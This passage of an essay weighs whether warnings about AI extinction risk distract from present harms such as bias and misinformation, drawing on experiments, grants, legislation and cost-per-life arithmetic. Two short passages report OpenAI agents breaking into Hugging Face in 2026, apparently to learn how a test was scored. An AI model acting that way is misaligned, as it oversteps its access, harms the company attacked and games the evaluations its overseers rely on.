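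The only result that supports the distraction claim comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42, adjusted P = .051). The result shouldn't be dismissed for narrowly missing the usual threshold of .05. But the same people rated immediate harms as, if anything, somewhat more likely, so it isn't clear that they were less concerned overall.

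Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the fall. The published figures imply that it was precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, at least among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, so Study 3 could have missed an effect confined to Britain, but chance is a simpler explanation for the fall in Study 2.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias or misinformation. It also agrees with the pandemic surveys, in which concern about one danger did not displace concern about others. The experiments are much weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate every danger highly on its own scale, whereas an editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose among them.

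The control group read no headlines, so the extinction headlines didn't replace anything either. Critics of extinction warnings fear that people will read them instead of articles about immediate harms. To test that, researchers would compare the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms, which is closer to the choice an editor makes.

The experiment gave participants five headlines in one sitting, so it can't show what happens to someone who sees mostly stories about superintelligence for two years. It also didn't include newsrooms, foundations, regulators or legislatures. Officials could move money from one problem to another while public concern about both stayed the same.

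### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Time spent on extinction risk from AI may come from topics other than AI's present harms, so limited time alone doesn't make the distraction claim true. Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 days of hearings a year, six on present harms from AI and 14 on other technology, such as broadband. After a wave of warnings, it adds four days on extinction. Present harms lose nothing if those days come from the time for broadband, but lose most of their time if the days come from the six. The warnings might also persuade the committee to spend more days on AI in general, in which case present harms could gain time.

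*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction claim into steps and examines whether existential-risk talk causes each one. One step is that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. The analysis suggests that executives are prominent because of the power and money they already had. That seems right about the heads of the largest companies, who would get a meeting with a minister whatever they wanted to discuss. Their existing power less obviously explains what they choose to discuss in those meetings.

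Government action in 2023 gives the distraction claim little support. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the testing of powerful models. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and liability for AI-generated content. However, bills are easy to introduce, and most never become law.

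The British summit that November fits the claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. This division of work is reasonable, but it helps people with present problems only if those bodies and governments do their share.

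Foundations didn't abandon groups that work on present harms, at least at first. These are some of the grants they made before and after the warnings of spring 2023:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years |
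| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings. The table covers only three well-known groups, so a small charity whose application failed would not appear in it.

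Public interest in the critics also held up. Several of them gained Twitter followers faster after extinction became a news story, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to argue the other side. A simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 estimates how searches for 14 topics changed with searches for existential risk from AI, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten topics the effect could have been zero. As searches for existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, also rose, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" fell. Copyright covers far more than AI, and the estimates are reliable only if nothing else was driving both sets of searches.

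All of this evidence has the same weakness, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased interest in everything to do with AI. If total funding for work on AI's risks tripled while the share for present harms fell from 60 to 30 per cent, groups working on present harms would have 50 per cent more money and could still correctly say that their share had halved. The grant figures can't show whether extinction warnings cost these groups any funding, because that depends on whether the new money would have existed without the warnings.

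More recent evidence suggests that existential risk doesn't dominate news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranks the risks in AI news around the world by how often they appear. Societal risks, such as economic and political ones, come first, followed by risks to legal rights, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Existential risks come fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

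*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with academic papers on AI risk. Journalists give more weight to misuse and misinformation than researchers do. Misinformation ranked only seventh among the risks in the academic papers. These rankings are good evidence against the complaint that the media talk only about doom. They can't show whether coverage of one risk displaces coverage of another, because even a subject ranked fifth takes up some space, and a ranking doesn't show what editors would otherwise have printed there.

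No comparable tally of grants or hearing time seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. Legislators have continued to act against present harms, as with the 2026 European ban on apps that make fake nude images. The same amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a loss for people whom biased software harms today. The reason was probably the cost of the rules to companies rather than fear of extinction, which would more naturally lead to stricter rules.

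Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, a specialist in the subject, doesn't think climate change has distracted governments from it. In his view, rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The air in richer countries has kept improving, though it might have improved faster if climate change had never become an issue.

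### Records that would settle the question

Legislatures already publish most of the records researchers would need to test the distraction claim. Researchers could classify every hearing, bill and amendment on technology since about 2020 by the harm it dealt with, and count the hours. They could then study moments when extinction suddenly became news for reasons unrelated to present harms, as when company leaders signed the statement in May 2023. If hours on present harms then fell below their earlier trend while hours on broadband and other technology held steady, the claim would have real support. If the hours spent on extinction came from broadband instead, the claim would be wrong about legislatures.

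Counting hours of hearings would miss a hearing that nobody scheduled because the staff were busy. Regulators' staffing plans would help, since they show how many people an agency assigned to discrimination cases and how many to advanced models. Interviews with committee staff could reveal what else they had planned to do, preferably soon, before they forget.

To study foundations, researchers most need complete budgets and rejected applications. A programme officer who turned down a project on biased software knows whether she did so because the money had gone to work on extinction, or because a new donor would fund only work on extinction and would otherwise have given to a museum. Newspapers could be easier to study because their archives show what they printed each day, and some editors keep lists of the stories they considered for the front page but dropped.

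Researchers could also run an experiment, giving legislative staff a briefing on extinction, on present harms or on neither, and then asking them to divide 20 days of hearings among a dozen subjects. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who could give everything a high score, the staff would have to give some subjects fewer days to give others more. Their answers would be hypothetical, but they would show whether the days for extinction came from other AI problems or from subjects unrelated to AI.

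## The argument for putting immediate problems first

Even if warnings about extinction distracted nobody, people could still argue that money and effort should go first to problems that are hurting people now. The argument is strongest for a donor choosing between a proven health programme and a speculative attempt to prevent a catastrophe. It is weaker for rich governments, which already spend far more per life saved than such a donor would and could afford both. The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce that chance, and nobody can measure either very well.

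### Distraction and priorities

The distraction claim is about the effects of talking about existential risk, while the priority claim is that present harms should come first, whatever those effects are. Either can be true without the other. Suppose the trustees of a charity spend a year studying malaria and asteroid strikes with equal care, then give all their money to asteroid research. They were not distracted, but they may have chosen badly. Conversely, a family that forgets a dripping tap because of a kitchen fire has been distracted, but is still right to deal with the fire.

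So Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines didn't reduce concern about AI's present harms leaves the priority claim untouched.

The best argument for putting immediate problems first is that present harms are certain, have identifiable victims, have remedies that people can test, and fall mostly on people with little power. Suppose the police arrest a delivery driver for a robbery because face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a video. Nobody has to estimate the chance of this harm, because it has happened. The driver can describe how it affected him and ask for compensation. The city can forbid arrests based only on a software match, then count wrongful arrests a year later to see whether the ban worked. The driver probably couldn't get the rule changed by himself, so he needs other people's help more than a company director would.

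Extinction differs in all these respects. The most serious difference is that nobody could tell from the record whether a programme to prevent it was working. By contrast, if mosquito nets don't reduce malaria in a district, health workers will see that in the clinics and can try something else.

Having identifiable victims is a weaker reason to put a problem first. Knowing in advance who the victims will be makes it easier to help them and to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't make their deaths any worse.

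The point about power is moral. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests that people who work on AI's present harms tend to give priority to the worst off, while people who work on extinction tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) argues that unregulated digital technology harms already marginalised groups most, mainly in poorer countries. But a catastrophe wouldn't spare these groups. Famine after a nuclear war would probably kill the poorest first, and people not yet born have no power at all. Concern for the powerless is a good reason to help poor people now, but it doesn't clearly count against preventing catastrophes.

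### Who puts present harms first

In March 2023, three days after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a reply (DAIR, 2023). Gebru wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. They complained that the letter ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, immigrants facing automated border checks, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

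Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later extended the list in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They mention wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their staff. They call the danger of extinction imaginary and write that language models can't reason.

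Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in affects only one of their two reasons for putting present harms first, because it makes a catastrophe easier to believe in but leaves the people AI is already hurting with just as strong a claim to attention. More capable AI may also hurt more people in the same ways.

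Other people put present harms first without dismissing other risks. In an article described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker and her fellow bioethicists accept that nuclear weapons, climate change and new infectious diseases could kill enormous numbers of people, but object to adding speculation about AI to the list. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sets out the position of a group that works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making human-level AI the sole focus. A working group that included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, went further, saying that present harms and uncertain future dangers both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

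### Poverty, disease and the far future

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case, in which the neglected problems are mainly poverty and disease. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that more than a million people, many of them children, die every year of tropical diseases that we know how to prevent. He complained that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, had moved "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars a year to AI safety from work that saves a life for about $5,000.

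The larger figure looks too high. Thorstad's interviewer, Jacob Haimes, added up the donations he could find and estimated that philanthropists spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024. The biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave slightly more than twice as much to global health as to AI safety. Some of the AI money might never have gone to health. Still, $180 million would save 36,000 people at $5,000 a life, so Thorstad's complaint is serious even if the smaller figure is right.

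His main target is longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. He has some sympathy with this modest version but rejects the stronger claim that improving the far future matters more than anything else people could do now. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces the stronger claim to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. She points to a 2003 article in which Nick Bostrom argued that settling space would be so valuable that protecting the possibility should be our top moral priority. This history shows how much the argument relies on people who may never exist, though it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

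Thorstad has a more direct objection, which arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century. It can expect to survive about four more centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If we removed this century's risk completely and later risks stayed the same, it could expect to survive five. The gain is one century, and would be the same if the risk were 10 or 30 per cent. That is worth a great deal, but it is far less than the vast future longtermists hope to save. The gain would be that large only if the risk fell steeply after the present dangerous period. Thorstad says the most popular reason for expecting such a fall is that a superintelligent AI will protect us, and he finds this poorly supported.

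Thorstad also doubts that AI is as dangerous as longtermists think. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money would help with most of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other things. He argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity. He concludes that doubts about this make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

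That inference is sound, but the doubts may have weakened since Thorstad published the paper in June 2026. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, apparently to learn how a test was scored. Permanently disempowering humanity would be a far bigger step, but the agents resembled the bank robber more than he expected advanced systems to.

### Whether talk of doom helps AI companies

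Many of these critics also say that warnings of doom serve the companies that build AI. Bender and Hanna accuse corporate laboratories of using frightening research to draw regulators' attention to imaginary dangers. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The charge is plausible, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and a company would probably rather discuss a hypothetical machine than a lawsuit from artists whose work it copied.

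The charge fits less well with how companies have responded to actual legislation. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. If talk of catastrophe reliably protected companies from regulation, they wouldn't have needed to fight a bill that grew out of it. They may still like vague warnings, though, even if they oppose specific rules.

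Knowing who profits from a warning isn't enough to determine whether it is true. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger.

Thorstad suggests looking at where the money ends up. Buying mosquito nets moves wealth from rich countries to poor ones, while paying a research laboratory in California concentrates it further. This is a fair way to see who gets paid, but it doesn't reliably show who benefits, because a Californian laboratory working on a malaria vaccine would fail the test too. Thorstad discloses that effective altruists paid for much of his early research on longtermism and that he now has a grant from a fund with Silicon Valley money.

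### The Distraction Argument, step by step

Most versions of the distraction claim appear in interviews and opinion pieces, which rarely spell out every step. Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
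   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues question whether the premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

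Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, and a richer industry could also pay for more work on present harms.

They add that the executives were already rich and powerful, and that tobacco and energy companies also had great influence over policy but usually played risks down.

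Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google took its image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that present harms can hurt a company's brand. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. The researchers take this to mean that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. They concede that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about hypothetical systems and playing down present harms.

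On legislation, they point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also question whether these effects show distraction, because attention and resources aren't always fixed. But they accept that some measures compete. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

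They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That fairly describes the evidence they had, but the conclusion has less support if they mean that distraction isn't happening, since nobody has yet counted the committee hours or rejected grant applications that would show it. Their reconstruction also requires critics to prove more than they need to, because one of the four effects could be enough to cause distraction. The OpenAI example proves little, as a company can silence its staff and still talk about the distant future in public.

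Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's judgement calls more carefully, such as which explanation of the investment boom is simplest. It doesn't refute the paper, just as companies' profits don't refute their warnings.

### How small a chance is worth taking seriously

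The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

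For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept, taking as a starting point the safety record of airlines, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because with 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, about as many as in a few airliner crashes.

Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside must be very sure of being right, and that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have been. An obvious objection is that, by this reasoning, a person could demand almost any precaution by describing a bad enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right about that, since AI researchers' typical estimate was 5 per cent.

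We can use his principle to decide which dangers to investigate, but not how much to spend on them. A smell of gas is always worth checking, even if it doesn't always justify replacing the boiler. Someone could accept everything Price says, want governments to employ plenty of experts on AI risk, and still give most of her own money to malaria programmes. Price wants the same community to work on both short-term and long-term risks.

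Another reason for putting present problems first is that the risk of extinction from AI might not be urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objects to the statement on extinction that AI company leaders had just signed. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the leaders really believed their next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that year that an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, so people would have many chances to intervene.

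Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system much better than people at planning and persuasion might get past the later safeguards, so the most useful time to act is before anyone builds it. How soon we must start also depends on how long the remedy takes, so a danger ten years away is already urgent if the remedy takes ten years.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley make a case for more government spending on preventing catastrophes that doesn't depend on future generations. They believe the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would never accept that. They rely instead on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only what people would pay for their own safety.

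They propose that the United States pay for a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccines against the most worrying families of viruses, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The calculation goes like this:

- They combine published estimates into a 17 per cent chance per century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That is about 1.85 per cent per decade.
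- They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut that decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- This would save an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

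The benefit is well above the cost, and about 80 per cent of it would go to Americans who are already alive. But the 0.1-point reduction is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That seems reasonable, but no data could rule out one in ten thousand. At that rate, the package would cost several times what it was worth to Americans.

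### What it costs to save a life

Shulman and Thornley compare their package with what the American government pays for safety. Donors like those Thorstad wants to persuade have cheaper options. Suppose a donor has $100 million a year. A proven health programme that saves a life for $5,000 would save 20,000 people. Alternatively, she could pay for work to prevent a pandemic that would kill 1 billion people and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. If the work removed 1 per cent of that chance, the calculation would be:

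cost per expected life saved = yearly cost ÷ (yearly chance × share of the chance removed × deaths)

= $100 million ÷ (0.001 × 0.01 × 1 billion) = $10,000

On these numbers, the health programme saves twice as many lives. But the answer changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Work removes 10% of the chance | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
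| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

The most expensive case costs 10,000 times as much per life as the cheapest. To match the health programme, the work has to lower the yearly chance of the pandemic by 1 in 50,000. The larger that chance is to begin with, the smaller the share of it the work has to remove.

The value of spending to prevent a catastrophe depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on how likely the catastrophe is, but public arguments are mostly about the likelihood. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an economic model in which it is worth giving up at least 10 per cent of all consumption, every year, to avoid even a low risk of doom from AI. The model assumes that this spending removes the risk completely, whereas a real programme would remove an unknown share of it and may remove none.

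A donor who is unsure how much the pandemic work would reduce the risk can use the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the work has a 1-in-10 chance of removing 10 per cent of the risk and otherwise does nothing, the average reduction is 1 per cent, and saving a life costs $10,000 as before. If there is also a 1-in-20 chance that the work backfires and raises the risk by 10 per cent, the average reduction falls to half a per cent and the cost doubles to $20,000.

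Researchers can also check the estimate for the health programme against trials and death records, while the estimate for the pandemic work comes from judgement. A donor who compares fifty speculative projects and picks the one with the best estimate will probably pick one whose estimate is too optimistic. This is a strong reason to prefer the health programme when the two estimates are close, but a much weaker one when the pandemic work looks a hundred times better.

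By the same method, Shulman and Thornley's package would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. They think a cut in the risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. To reach $5,000, the package would have to cut the decade's risk by 1.6 of its 1.85 percentage points. The package as a whole is therefore much more cost-effective than American road safety measures but much less so than mosquito nets, although individual parts of it could do much better than the average.

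A donor and a government may therefore reach different answers. Preventing a million deaths a year at $5,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over a decade, an eighth of the price of the package. The actual cost would be higher, because health workers would have to reach more remote villages, but a rich country could still pay for both. In 2025 the United States instead closed its foreign aid agency, for reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

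If the catastrophe were extinction, counting people not yet born would raise the number of lives at stake far above 1 billion and lower the cost per life accordingly. The same calculation also counts against funding work on AI's present harms. Biased hiring software ruins careers but rarely kills anyone, so a donor who cared only about saving lives cheaply would choose nets over that work too. Gebru or Bender could reply that companies have a duty to stop harming people, whether or not the same money would do more good elsewhere. That is a good answer for a regulator or a company, but it doesn't tell a donor what to support.

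### Measures that serve both aims

People who disagree about priorities may still want some of the same measures. Seth Baum argued in 2015 that people can support more work on preventing catastrophes without caring about the far future. Better protection against pandemics is the clearest example. Shulman and Thornley note that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the chance to 0.8 per cent. They expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost less than that, so the measures would pay for themselves even if nothing worse than Covid-19 ever came. The laboratories and masks included in these measures would also help against an engineered virus.

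But a measure can serve both aims without being the best choice for either. Covid-19 killed about 20 million people worldwide, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would save about 40,000 expected lives a year. At a cost of $32 billion, that is $800,000 per life. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding economic damage, and the nets save far more lives per dollar unless the measures also prevent something much worse than Covid-19.

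Refuges, which would keep a small group alive to rebuild civilisation, serve only the long-term aim. Suppose a refuge costs $10 million a year and could keep 1,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. On average, it would save one life a year, at $10 million per life. A longtermist might still want it, because those 1,000 people could have billions of descendants. For anyone concerned with people alive today, it is very poor value. Shulman and Thornley accept this, and say governments should build refuges only if present citizens are willing to pay for them.

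With AI, some of the overlap arises because early decisions limit later ones, a point Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made in a 2019 article that Price quotes. If governments let companies sell systems without outside inspection, it may be very hard to demand inspections once the systems are more powerful and half the economy uses them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan likewise argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue, in a paper summarized in an online post called *Article Summary*, that existing AI can raise other existential risks, for example by changing the balance of power between states and companies.

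Carina Prunkl (also one of Swoboda's co-authors) and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading labels because they mix up several questions: how advanced the AI is, when the harm would occur, how long it would last, how sure we are of it, and how extreme it would be. For example, a lasting loss of democracy through today's surveillance software would be an extreme long-term harm from near-term technology.

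Outside testing before release probably serves both aims, since the same inspectors could check a model for bias and for the ability to help make a weapon. But they would need different tests, and a law could easily fund only one kind. Even Gebru and her colleagues agreed with the pause letter on one measure, marking synthetic media so people can recognize it. That would help against fraud and misinformation but do little to keep a very capable AI under control.

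Some people go further and argue from this overlap that the risk of extinction needs hardly any separate work. They say AI can become that dangerous only if people are careless, greedy or badly regulated, and that we already have good reasons to correct those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme cases to find out which failings matter most, and that with a superintelligent AI, humanity might get only one chance to get it right. A regulator who has learned from a hundred biased hiring programs will regulate better, but may still not know how to recognise a system that hides its aims.

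### Money, experts and public attention

The argument about nets and pandemics is about how to divide money. It doesn't follow that experts and public attention should be divided in the same way.

Funders can move money from AI research to mosquito nets much faster than researchers can move between the two fields. A researcher who understands how language models work would need years of retraining to join a malaria programme and might save few lives there, but she could be one of a few hundred people able to test whether a model is deceiving its users. She could reasonably work on AI safety and donate part of her salary to buy nets. A country might sensibly do the same, spending most of its aid budget on fighting disease while many of its best computer scientists work on AI risk.

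Public attention is most useful where something changes because many people know about a problem. Everyone with a telephone should know that criminals can imitate a relative's voice, and telling them costs very little. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, takes money and specialists. Legislators have to know about it, but wider publicity might do more to interest would-be attackers than to make anyone safer. Malaria nets need a lot of money but only enough attention in donor countries to protect the aid budget. Rules for the most powerful AI systems need experts to write them and enough concerned voters to get them passed.

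Spending ten minutes on a newspaper article about extinction doesn't use up money that could have bought bed nets. The editor might still have done better to print a different article, perhaps about voice fraud, but comparing costs per life saved can't settle that.
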